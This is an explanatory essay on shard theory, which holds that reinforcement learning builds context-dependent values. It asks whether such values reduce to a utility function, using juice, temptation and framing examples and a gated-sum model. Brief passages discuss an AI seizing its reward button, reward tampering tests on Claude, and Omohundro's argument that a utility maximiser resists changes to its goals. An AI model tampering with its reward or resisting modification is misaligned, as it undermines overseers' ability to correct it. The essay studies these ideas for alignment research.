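# Shard theory: context-dependent learned values and whether they add up to one utility function

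## What is a shard, and how is one supposed to form?

Shard theory is an account of how an agent gets its values through learning. It holds that a person or a trained AI system comes out of learning with many separate influences on its decisions, rather than one fixed objective. Each influence, called a shard, is strong in some situations and weak or absent in others. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, developed most of the theory in 2022. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collected a dozen essays on it, the first of which appeared that July on LessWrong, a forum where much AI alignment research first comes out.

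The essays are about humans as much as machines. Humans are the only known general intelligences that have acquired human values, so Pope and Turner wanted to know how people acquire them within a lifetime. Filan (2023), interviewing Pope, introduced the theory as a perspective focused on what AI training and human learning have in common. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell (2022) gives the narrower aim of explaining how a learner's reward schedule relates to the values it ends up with.

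One question about an agent of this kind is whether its many influences still add up to a single objective. Decision theory defines "a single objective" exactly, and reward in machine learning is a different quantity that is easily mistaken for it.

### Rewards, policies and utilities

Reinforcement learning trains a system through feedback on what it does. The system (the agent) receives observations and takes actions, and from time to time the training process issues a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent goes from situations to actions; in modern systems a neural network implements it, and training consists in adjusting the network's parameters. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest of the "policy-gradient" algorithms that Turner mainly had in mind, the adjustment after an action is

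Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇θ, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that situation. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely in that situation and in others that the network processes similarly, while a negative reward makes it less likely. R appears in the update rule but need not be an input to the network.

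Some agents also have a world model, a learned representation of how things are and what their actions would cause. An agent with a world model can plan, which here means comparing imagined courses of action before taking one.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Take an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, a pair that Turner uses as an example, and suppose that it chooses among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function represents the agent's preferences exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

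- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or counts them as equally good. It never leaves a pair unranked.
- Transitivity: if it likes a dog at least as much as a diamond, and a diamond at least as much as nothing, then it likes a dog at least as much as nothing.
- Continuity: if a dog is best, a diamond in the middle and nothing worst, then some gamble between the dog and nothing is exactly as good as the diamond for certain.
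- Independence: if it prefers one lottery to another, it keeps that preference when the same chance of the same third thing dilutes both.

For example, if an agent is indifferent between a certain diamond and a 60 per cent chance of a dog, we can assign utilities of 1 to the dog, 0.6 to the diamond and 0 to nothing. The zero point and scale are arbitrary, but the agent's preferences fix the ratios between differences in utility. An agent can satisfy the theorem's four conditions without computing any utilities, so a collection of shards might still behave as if it had one utility function.

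### The juice example

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby and a pouch of juice to explain how a shard forms. The baby's brain has innate circuitry that produces reward when the tongue detects sugar, but at first it has no concept of juice. Suppose the baby grabs a pouch in front of it, as it grabs at most things, and some juice reaches its mouth. Reward follows, and the brain then performs credit assignment, which strengthens the computations that were active beforehand and contributed to the result. One of these is roughly "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, reach for it". An episode like this, called a reinforcement event, makes the baby more likely to reach the next time a pouch appears.

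So far the baby has only a reflex, which is useless when the pouch is behind the baby. But sometimes the baby turns round for an unrelated reason and sees the pouch, which triggers the reflex. Reward follows again, and this time credit assignment also strengthens the turning, because it led to a situation where an older computation already worked. The baby therefore learns to respond first to sugar in its mouth, then to a pouch within reach, and then to one elsewhere in the room.

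Meanwhile, the brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel next. This gives the baby a world model, in which a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Computations can then respond to the modelled pouch as they did to the visible one. For example, a computation can make the baby crawl to the kitchen if there is probably juice there.

Planning develops last. An older child can think through several courses of action, and by then it is motivated by more than juice. One plan may end in the kitchen and another with a parent in the next room, and the child can't carry out both at once. Pope and Turner describe the process that selects a plan as a kind of bidding. An active juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice by firing in a way that made such plans more likely in the past. It may also bid against plans that, according to the world model, end without juice. Bidding is a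 metaphor for influencing what the planner produces. The juice-shard doesn't have to represent a price or a rival, and its bid is not a utility, though the two are easy to confuse.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the essay of the same name, gives a social example. When someone sees a friend smile and reward follows, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This creates a contextual influence in favour of friendship. The same process with a dog instead of a friend creates a dog-shard.

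A shard is a set of learned computations that influence decisions in certain contexts and were strengthened by similar past reinforcement events. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the reflex of reaching for a visible juice pouch. A shard's context is whatever input reaches it inside the agent, including thoughts as well as perceptions, so just remembering that there is juice in the fridge activates an adult's juice-shard. A bid is a shard's influence for or against an action or plan.

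Shards under this definition vary greatly in sophistication. The baby's juice-shard is a handful of reflexes, while an adult's career-shard may include circuits that look for plans, anticipate obstacles and set intermediate goals. Even so, Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents, each with its own picture of the world and its own planner. The circuits in a shard share a history of reinforcement and influence behavior in the same direction, which leaves the shard's boundaries rather loose. One early reader of the essay asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether training can reassign neurons from one shard to another. The 2022 essays give no formal definition that would settle these questions.

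### Why the baby ends up wanting juice and not reward

Turner argued in July 2022 that the baby learns to value juice itself, rather than as a means to reward, even though sugar reward did all the strengthening. Much of the theory depends on this argument. Credit assignment works on the computations that are present, and the baby's concerned pouches, hands and mouths. It had no thoughts about its own reward circuitry for reward to strengthen. By the time the child is old enough to learn that the circuitry exists, it already has shards for juice, people and dogs, and these shape how it uses the information. Someone who considers "wireheading" (stimulating the brain's reward centres directly) can foresee a future with plenty of reward but no friends, and their friendship-shard bids against it.

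In Turner's version for machines, a person presses a button that triggers a reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever circuits recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its circuits. It could seize the button, but it can predict that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. It evaluates this plan using the circuits that training built around rubbish, so it has a reason to reject it. Turner concludes that reward is best regarded as a tool that carves patterns of thought into an agent. Reward does not specify how good various outcomes are, so it is not a utility function, and one cannot infer a trained agent's values from it.

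Turner made the opposing view testable by defining a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably picks reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He illustrated the choice with pizza, conceding in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He added that pleasure and the brain's reward signal may well be different things, but also accepted that people have some weaker values directed at reward itself.

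One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who for the most part care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Another objection cites theorems showing that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest possible reward. These theorems assume very thorough exploration. To meet that assumption, an agent would have to try every action, including taking every drug on the far side of the world, and a real agent would soon die doing this.

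I think the selection reply is right that selection alone does not establish that an agent pursues reward, but it does not establish the contrary either. That depends on the kind of algorithm, and the argument applies less widely than its slogan suggests. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* ties it to a distinction between direct optimisers, which search for the action with the best score when they have to decide, and amortised ones, which learn responses during training and store them for later use. Policy-gradient training is amortised, and on this reading shards are cached behaviours. Turner himself expected reward to be the target of AIXI, an idealised agent that explicitly plans to maximise it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern thinks such cases are common, and that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

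This disagreement is partly about wording, since a learning algorithm can optimize for reward while the policy it produces pursues something else. The rest is about planning. Humans plan, at least for important decisions, and so does the older child in the juice example. Reward is the child's target if the planner scores imagined futures by predicted reward, but not if shards score them by whether they contain juice. The REINFORCE rule doesn't determine which of these happens. Turner expected his conclusions to carry over to agents that plan with a world model, but he did not show that they do.

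By 2025 Turner had withdrawn the claim that a system early in reinforcement learning will have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. The claim may hold for babies, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking systems more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually into rewriting its own reward function, and Claude hardly ever did. He acknowledges that this tests only reward tampering. A model might also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and nobody has a reliable way to tell that motive from others that lead to the same behaviour.

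### Three assumptions about the brain

The juice story assumes three things about the brain. First, the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch, starting from connections that are close to random at the local scale. Second, it learns by predicting its own upcoming inputs, which produces its world model. Third, it does reinforcement learning, driven by crude reward circuits that the genes specify.

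Turner supported the first claim with an argument about what the genome can specify. It is hard to find the concept "tree" inside a trained neural network, because nothing fixes in advance where the concept will form. The same is true of a concept such as death in the brain, so the genome cannot directly wire in a fear of death, and many values must be learned.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, attacked this in October 2022 as a version of the blank-slate view of human nature. He thought the same argument would imply that genes can't build hearts or retinas. Genes can build these without access to a finished organ, because variants that happen to build a better one spread. Most of his case was empirical. Behaviour geneticists measure heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin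 studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49 per cent and usually little effect of the family environment that siblings share. For political values, heritability is about 40 per cent. Miller also noted that heritability often rises with age (for intelligence, from around 20 per cent in infancy to around 80 per cent in adulthood), whereas a theory that experience steadily builds up values would seem to predict a fall.

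Turner had already answered a similar complaint from another reader by noting that mathematical ability is heritable too, yet evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded it. Genes might instead affect the settings of the learning process, such as how fast a region of the brain learns or how its neurons are initially connected. Shard theory's proponents also told Miller that the theory allows reward circuitry to differ between people or change over a lifetime.

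I think this is a fair answer to the heritability figures themselves. No gene encodes a position on tax policy, so genes must influence political values indirectly, and learning settings are a plausible route. This can also help explain why heritability rises with age, because people whose brains learn differently go on to seek out different experiences. But the answer is in tension with the view, common among shard theorists, that values depend a good deal on the order of a learner's experiences and rather little on its architecture. If inherited settings account for a large part of how people's values differ, then the same rewards may produce different values in a learner with different settings, and an artificial network's settings are nothing like a brain's.

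Miller also raised wireheading. He said that people exploit their own reward systems with drugs, video games and social media, and that the theory should explain why one person becomes addicted to fentanyl and another does not. The person he was talking to replied that hardly anyone seeks out an electrode to stimulate their brain's reward system, although many have heard of the idea. Both observations are compatible with shards, since a person's existing values may oppose one temptation and not another. That flexibility is a weakness in a theory of human behaviour, at least until someone can predict which shard will determine what a person does.

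*Shard theory: is it true for humans* (2024) later checked the theory against psychology and neuroscience, and found that its emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning. But it objected that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the juice example implies. In that example, the baby's values build up from one rewarded moment to the next, and it is less clear how the theory would explain a person who adopts a value after being persuaded of it.

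### How much of the theory is new

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), wrote a mixed review of Pope and Turner's essay. He thought most of its claims were at least approximately true, and credited it with getting some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. But he said almost all of the true claims had already appeared in models of the mind as a group of agents and in work on predictive processing and active inference, which holds that the brain predicts its inputs and acts to make those predictions come true. He found the new claims mostly confused, including the argument about what the genome can reach and the intuitions about reinforcement learning. He also complained that the new vocabulary kept alignment researchers from finding the older literature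 and outsiders from contributing.

Kulveit had already proposed a similar model in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. In that model, layers of the brain predict the world, and a few of their predictions, such as "not being hungry", are fixed. The brain acts to make these fixed predictions come true, and something like subagents emerges from the conflicts between them. Kulveit's subagents therefore come from built-in predictions, while Pope and Turner's shards come from a history of reinforcement. Kulveit's greatest doubt about shard theory was its most distinctive claim, which is about what reward does to a learner.

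The bidding also closely matches an earlier account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, as a reader of the essay noticed. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum. The strength of the signal depends on the circumstances, so a nearby predator makes the signal for fleeing very strong. The striatum lets the strongest signal through to the muscles and blocks the rest. Pope and Turner's planner has a harder task, because it has to produce one coherent plan that several shards may all influence.

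## How does a set of shards differ from one fixed utility function?

Pope and Turner say that values differ from a utility function in two ways: they bid for and against options instead of grading them, and they vary with context instead of staying constant. A set of shards might still behave as if it had one utility function, so the two descriptions don't obviously conflict.

### Bids and grades

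A utility function that gives a dog 1 and a diamond 0.6 also gives a number to every other future, including those the agent will never think of. An ideal planner searches all of them for the highest number. Shards instead make bids while the agent is deciding. The dog-shard can bid for a plan that ends with a dog, and it can also influence which plans the agent considers. If remembering a dog has tended to lead to plans with dogs in them, reinforcement will have made the dog-shard likely to call up such memories at useful moments. It may also bid for more time to think about visiting the kennel. Unlike the ideal planner, the agent never weighs a possibility that nothing brings to mind.

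A set of shards and a fixed utility function are different mechanisms, but the difference may be undetectable from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the planner adds up the shards' bids for each plan and carries out the plan with the largest total. If each plan's total is the same in every context, the agent chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. The difference could become visible if the bids change with context. An agent whose dog-shard is strong at a kennel and whose diamond-shard is strong at a jeweller's may take the dog at the kennel and the diamond at the jeweller's, even if it could have had either one in both places.

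Udell sees shards as the form utility functions take in bounded, trained agents, not as an alternative to them. On his account, a complete ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, so the brain holds a lossy compression of it, made of a few shards that each stand for one term of the function. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if maximising a blend of these terms. If they negotiate badly, the agent may behave like someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. The person's other shards keep the drinking-shard inactive by steering the person away from anything to do with alcohol, until a stray reminder activates it and it takes over.

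"Compression" suggests that there was once a full utility function to compress, but the baby in the juice story never has a complete ranking of worlds. Udell's own account of moral reflection also counts against the idea. He imagines shards converging on a common rule that satisfies each one in the contexts where it is active, and he notes that this leaves the rule undetermined elsewhere. Many utility functions would then agree in the contexts where shards are active and disagree in all others. His view is more convincing as a claim about what a set of shards might develop into than about what it already encodes.

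### Rational agents, subagents and shards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates two claims that people often hold together. The descriptive claim is that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The normative claim is that being rational means maximising expected utility. Shard theory conflicts with the descriptive claim, but someone could accept everything Pope and Turner say about babies and juice and still think that an ideally rational agent would maximise expected utility.

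In the rational-agent picture, an agent consists of one ranking of possible worlds and a good method of searching for actions that lead to the best of them. In the subagent picture, one mind contains several such agents, each maximising its own utility function, and some process combines their preferences into an action. The shard picture does not assume that the parts are rational. A shard may be inactive most of the time, and it need not plan at all. A baby with a juice-shard and a shard for interacting with adults can therefore turn back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice.

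In another respect, shard theory is stricter than subagent models like Kulveit's, because it rules out built-in desires, which such models often allow.

The 2022 essays do not specify how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how bids combine into an action. The shard picture therefore includes single-objective agents and subagents as special cases. An agent with one shard that is equally strong in every context has a single objective, and a handful of permanently active shards with their own planners are subagents. Whether shards differ observably from a utility function depends on what the utility function takes as input.

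### Outcomes, contexts and histories

Let o be an outcome, such as owning a dog, and let c be the context in which the agent decides. Let h be a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from beginning to end. There are three kinds of function that people might have in mind when they say that an agent has a utility function:

- u(o) gives each outcome one number, whatever the agent was seeing or thinking when it chose.
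- u(o, c) gives a number to each outcome in each context.
- U(h) gives a number to each complete history.

No function u(o) can describe the agent that takes the dog at the kennel and the diamond at the jeweller's. The kennel choice requires u(dog) > u(diamond), and the jeweller's requires the reverse. This is a counterexample to fixed values only if the dog and the diamond would have the same consequences in both places. Someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days, for example, has a constant preference for staying dry without carrying things, even though the choice changes with the weather.

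A function u(o, c) can represent an agent that prefers the dog at the kennel and the diamond at the jeweller's. We can set u(dog, kennel) = 1 and u(diamond, kennel) = 0, and swap the numbers for the jeweller's. The agent's choices within any one context still have to be transitive. If the agent can choose which context to be in, numbers from different contexts also have to be comparable with one another.

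With U(h) the discipline disappears. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that whatever an agent does, there is a utility function over histories that it maximises. Take any deterministic policy π, and write a history as a series of observations and actions, h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …), where the small numbers count time steps and each o is now what the agent observes at that step. Define

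U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π takes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always produces a history that fits π, however the environment behaves, so its expected utility is 1. This is the maximum, so π maximises expected U. A policy that departs from π in a situation that might arise has an expected utility below 1. Shah's version gives the agent a point at each time step for taking the action that its policy prescribes, which has the same result.

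A utility function can be made to fit a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, or an agent whose dog-shard and diamond-shard take turns. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Policies that choose at random are a slight complication. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the dog and the diamond, a utility function can rate both results equally, but it would then rate an agent that always took the dog just as highly, so it doesn't capture the fact that the agent chooses at random.

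On this account, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, but that content depends on what counts as an outcome. A utility function is useful because it describes many choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, and a utility function replaces this list with 100 numbers, which also determine the agent's choices among lotteries. If the agent's choices also depend on which of 20 contexts it is in, u(o, c) needs 2,000 numbers in place of 99,000 pairwise choices. That is still much shorter, but we can't use the numbers for those 20 contexts to predict the agent's choices in another. U(h) doesn't shorten the description at all, because we have to know the agent's whole policy before we can write U(h) down.

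*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Others replied that nobody should care about functions like the twitching robot's, and that the interesting claim is that *simple* utility functions explain how capable agents behave. One critic gave the example of a bacterium swimming to find food. If food is the outcome, the claim that the bacterium maximises expected utility is a prediction about how it will swim, which could turn out to be wrong. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in cases like this. He had also said in his post that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

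The dispute between shards and utility functions must therefore be about u(o), with the list of outcomes fixed before anyone looks at the agent's choices. A function U(h) exists for every deterministic agent, so its existence can't count against shard theory. Anyone who uses u(o, c) instead accepts Pope and Turner's claim that values vary with context. That function is also extremely flexible if c includes everything that "context" covers in shard theory, because the agent's thoughts are part of its context and can differ even when it is in the same room. A defender of the fixed utility function needs a single u(o) that keeps predicting the agent's choices as its context changes.

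### Money now and money next year

Many people would rather have $500 today than $505 tomorrow, but would rather have $505 in 366 days than $500 in 365. According to shard theory, this happens because immediately available money activates a shard, or at least a subshard, that the thought of money next year barely activates. When both payments are a year away, the person compares them more calmly and chooses the larger.

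The standard economic model can't produce both choices. In that model, each day of delay multiplies the value of money by a constant δ. Preferring $500 today means 500 > 505δ, so δ is below about 0.990. Moving both payments back by 365 days multiplies both sides by δ³⁶⁵, so the preference doesn't change.

Even so, a different fixed utility function can produce both choices. Suppose a payment of x dollars after t days is worth x / (1 + 0.02t). Then $505 tomorrow is worth about $495.10 today, so the person takes the $500. But $500 in 365 days is worth about $60.24 today and $505 in 366 days is worth about $60.70, so the person waits for the $505. This is a single u(o) if an outcome is an amount of money together with a delay.

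A year later, the person who preferred the $505 faces the same two payments on the same two calendar dates, but takes the $500. If we describe the outcomes by calendar date, the ranking has reversed even though the payments haven't changed, so no single u(o) fits both choices. Whether this example counts against a fixed utility function therefore depends on whether "$505 on 2 March" and "$505 tomorrow" are the same outcome. People who regret taking the $500 presumably think they are the same.

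### Framing

Framing effects leave less room for redescription. A patient might agree to an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive but refuse one in which 10 per cent die. The operation and the chances are the same, so any u(o) gives both descriptions the same expected utility. On the shard account, mentioning death activates shards that mentioning survival does not, and the patient's answer depends on which shards are active.

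Psychologists had an explanation for this long before shard theory. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, contrasts utility theory, which is about how rational agents ought to choose, with prospect theory, which is about how people do choose. According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The textbook compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. The patient who hears "10 per cent die" takes everyone's survival as the reference point and so sees the deaths as losses.

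Prospect theory explains framing effects more specifically than shard theory does, because it predicts which descriptions should matter and in which direction. Two wordings that suggest the same reference point should get the same answer. Under shard theory, any difference in wording can have an effect if it activates different shards. To show that shards explain something prospect theory doesn't, researchers would need to find framing effects that no shift of reference point can explain, and have a way to predict them from what the person has learned.

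### Avoiding the sweets aisle

Some shoppers take a longer route round a supermarket to avoid passing the sweets. Pope and Turner consider this strange behaviour for an agent that maximises expected utility over things like sweets eaten, free time and health. Such an agent would decide whether to buy sweets and would have no need to avoid the aisle. The detour makes sense for an agent made of shards. Its sweets-shard is strongest when the agent can see sweets, so while that shard is still weak, the other shards can lead the agent along a route that keeps the sweets out of sight.

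Economists have represented the same behaviour with a fixed set of preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a decision in two periods. In the first period a person chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and in the second chooses an option from it. An ordinary utility maximiser never wants a smaller menu, because it can ignore the options it doesn't want. Gul and Pesendorfer's person may want one, and the value of a menu M is

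V(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

Here u represents the person's long-run ranking of the options, and v measures how tempting each one is. In the second period, the person picks the option on the menu with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option on the menu minus the v of the option chosen.

Suppose that going home without sweets has u = 5 and v = 0, and that buying sweets has u = 2. The values of the menus then depend on how tempting the sweets are:

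| Menu | Mild temptation, v(sweets) = 2 | Strong temptation, v(sweets) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No sweets available (the detour) | 5 | 5 |
| Sweets or no sweets (the aisle) | 5 − 2 = 3, and the shopper resists | 6 − 4 = 2, and the shopper gives in |
| Sweets only | 2 | 2 |

In the middle column, the shopper would resist the sweets but still prefers the detour because resisting is unpleasant. In the right-hand column, the detour prevents a purchase. Both u and v stay constant throughout. Avoiding the aisle is therefore compatible with a single utility function, as long as that function is defined over menus as well as what the person ends up eating. Pope and Turner's argument counts against a utility function over sweets, time and health, but not against one that also includes menus.

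The menu model also has limits. It assumes set betweenness, which means that the value of two merged menus can't be higher than the better menu's or lower than the worse one's. *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, argues that this rules out plausible and interesting forms of temptation. For example, a dieter might not know whether she will crave chocolate or crisps this evening. For her, a cupboard with salad, chocolate and crisps is worse than one with salad and either snack alone, because it will tempt her whichever craving she has. Set betweenness rules out this preference, since the full cupboard is just the other two merged. Other economists have loosened the model so that self-control weakens as temptation grows, which means giving up the independence condition as well.

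A shard theorist would expect the dieter's pattern, since chocolate and crisps can activate different shards. A more direct test would separate what the shopper can buy from what the shopper sees. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, temptation comes from the options on the menu. Sweets in full view behind locked glass should therefore not tempt the shopper, because they aren't available, while sweets for sale in plain boxes should tempt as much as visible ones if the shopper knows about them. If shards cause the avoidance, the locked sweets should still tempt the shopper somewhat, and the boxed ones should tempt less than they would in full view.

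Udell has a similar example on a longer time scale. Someone turns down an offer from a top law school, despite the money, for fear of becoming more egotistical there. Law school would strongly reinforce the person's egotistical shard, so the other shards steer the person away while they still can. They are trying to prevent value drift, which is change in an agent's values through further learning. Udell thinks this behaviour is mysterious if utility functions are fixed. But Shah's post mentions Omohundro's well-known argument that a system with a utility function will protect it from modification. If law school can alter what a person maximises, a utility maximiser has as much reason to stay away as a collection of shards does. The example is therefore evidence only against a utility function that nothing could ever change.

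### Preferences that people construct or infer

Behavioural economists have a theory of constructed preferences that is close to shard theory. It holds that when people choose, or say how well their life is going, they weigh many aspects of their experience on the spot rather than consulting a stored ranking, and the weights can depend on the circumstances. Both theories reject the idea that people have a hidden true utility function, but their aims differ. Economists in this tradition look for situations in which people choose with good information, and use these to work out what would benefit them. Shard theorists want to explain where the changeable weights come from.

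A different explanation is that context changes people's beliefs while their values stay the same. Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, develop this idea using an old puzzle about a diner. Offered salmon or steak, the diner orders salmon. The waiter then mentions frog legs, and the diner switches to steak. No u(o) over the two dishes can explain the switch, because the frog legs have no effect on the salmon or the steak. But a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, which makes steak a better bet.

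In Srivastava and Schrater's version the diner has learned from experience that in cheap restaurants salmon turns out to be the better choice with probability 0.7 and steak with probability 0.3, and that in upscale restaurants it is the other way round. If the diner thinks that the restaurant is cheap with probability p, the desirability of each dish is

R(salmon) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

R(steak) = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

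The diner prefers steak whenever p is below one half. He treats the restaurant as cheap until the waiter mentions frog legs, which lowers p. Srivastava and Schrater extend the approach to other effects that psychologists have found in choices between products. In the attraction effect, for example, adding a third product that resembles one of the original two but is clearly worse makes people favour the one it resembles. They treat the extra comparison as further evidence that the favoured product is good.

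They also claim to show that no utility function can take both an option and its context as inputs. This claim is too strong. Their proof treats a context as a set of options and then merges every context into the set of all options, so the contexts are no longer distinct. If we keep the two kinds of restaurant separate, the diner's four probabilities are a valid u(o, c). Even a constant u(o) can explain the behaviour if the outcomes are meals as the diner will experience them. The diner can prefer well-cooked steak to salmon, and salmon to burnt steak, in every restaurant.

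That makes the diner more like the person with the umbrella than like the agent at the kennel. We could tell the cases apart by giving the missing information at the start. If the diner already knows the chef is excellent, the mention of frog legs should make no difference. If the diner still switches, perhaps frog legs activate a shard that learned to favour richer food in fancier surroundings. Similarly, if a patient fully accepts that "90 per cent survive" and "10 per cent die" mean the same thing but still answers differently, the patient can't be drawing different conclusions about the operation.

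A constructed-preference theorist could explain any of these results by saying that the weights had shifted. A shard theorist could do the same, which is a problem for both theories. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* says that nobody has a way to quantify shard theory's concepts, which makes it hard to prove any shard explanation wrong. The claim about where shards come from has the best chance of setting shard theory apart. If two people have the same information and the same menu but different histories of reward, they should respond differently to the sight of sweets, and someone who knew their histories should be able to predict which of them will take the detour.

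## How can contextual activation be written as a mathematical model?

To predict a detour from someone's history of reward, we would need numbers for activation strengths and bids, and a rule for combining them. Pope and Turner specified none of these. A simple rule is to add up the bids, each weighted by how active its shard is. This gated sum is an illustration, and other rules fit their description about equally well. But it is precise enough to show when context-dependent values amount to one utility function.

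### The gated sum

Suppose an agent in context c has several actions to choose from. Let gᵢ(c) be the activation strength of shard i in that context, and let bᵢ(a, c) be its bid on action a. A positive bid favours the action and a negative bid opposes it. The score of the action is

S(a, c) = Σᵢ gᵢ(c) · bᵢ(a, c)

The activation strength acts as a gate that lets more or less of a shard's bid through. To turn scores into choices we can use the softmax function, which is common in neural networks. It gives action a the probability

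P(a | c) = exp S(a, c) / Σ exp S(a′, c)

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Actions with higher scores are more likely, but none is ever certain.

For example, the agent that cares about dogs and diamonds might have two possible actions, looking for dogs and looking for diamonds. Each shard bids 2 for its own action and 0 for the other. In the park, the dog-shard has an activation strength of 1 and the diamond-shard has 0.25. In the office, these strengths are reversed.

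| Context | Score for dogs | Score for diamonds | Probability of looking for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Office | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.18 |

The bids are the same in both places, so the whole difference comes from the activation strengths.

Adding the bids is an assumption, and it matters most when the agent can compromise. Suppose a jeweller keeps a dog, and each shard bids 1.2 for visiting her. At home, both shards have an activation strength of 0.625. The visit then scores 1.5, while looking for dogs and looking for diamonds each score 1.25, so the visit is the most likely choice. It would lose under a rule like the lamprey's, in which only the strongest signal counts, because each shard's gated bid for the visit is only 0.75. It would also lose if the agent picked one shard at random and did whatever that shard favoured most. Pope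 and Turner describe several shards influencing one coherent plan, which fits addition better than either rule. A weakness of addition is that no shard can veto a plan, since enough support from other shards can outweigh any bid against it.

The model also needs a rule for contexts with several features. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* uses an agent with a shard that likes doughnuts and a shard that likes being thin. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut-shard 10 units of bidding power and the thinness-shard 1. A doughnut in the next room gives them 5 and 1, and a mirror gives them 1 and 10. When the agent notices two of these things at once, we could either add the numbers or multiply them:

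| What the agent notices | Doughnut-shard and thinness-shard, adding | Doughnut-shard and thinness-shard, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut here, doughnut next door | 15 and 2 | 50 and 1 |
| Doughnut here, mirror here | 11 and 11 | 10 and 10 |

Under both rules, the mirror cancels out the doughnut. But the extra doughnut leaves the doughnut-shard 7.5 times as strong as the thinness-shard under addition, and 50 times as strong under multiplication. The ratio was 10 to 1 before the agent noticed the extra doughnut, so under addition a second doughnut oddly makes the doughnut-shard weaker relative to the thinness-shard. Multiplication has the opposite problem, since a few more doughnuts would make the thinness-shard negligible. The framework suggests that each further doughnut should probably count for less than the last, and leaves the exact rule to experiment.

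### How reward would change the strengths

We can apply the REINFORCE rule to the gated sum to see what a reinforcement event does to it. The derivatives it needs are

∂ log P(a | c) / ∂bᵢ(a, c) = gᵢ(c) · [1 − P(a | c)]

∂ log P(a | c) / ∂gᵢ(c) = bᵢ(a, c) − Σ P(a′ | c) · bᵢ(a′, c)

In the first formula, a shard's bid changes in proportion to its activation strength. If the agent looks for dogs in the park and reward follows, the dog-shard's bid for that action grows four times as fast as the diamond-shard's. The formula expresses the juice story's claim that credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active.

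The second formula compares a shard's bid for the chosen action with its average bid, weighted by the probability of each action. The dog-shard bid 2 for looking for dogs, above its average of 1.64, so its activation strength in the park rises. The diamond-shard bid 0, below its average of 0.36, so its strength there falls. If the step size times the reward is 0.1, the two strengths move from 1 and 0.25 to about 1.04 and 0.21. Even with the bids unchanged, the probability of looking for dogs rises from 0.82 to 0.84.

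If the office has its own activation strengths, the reward in the park doesn't change them. In a neural network, contexts share parameters, so the effect would spread to contexts that the network processes similarly to the park. But the rule doesn't ensure that the ratio between two shards' strengths stays the same across contexts. In the park, one reward has raised it from 4:1 to nearly 5:1. Whether the agent has a single utility function depends on these ratios.

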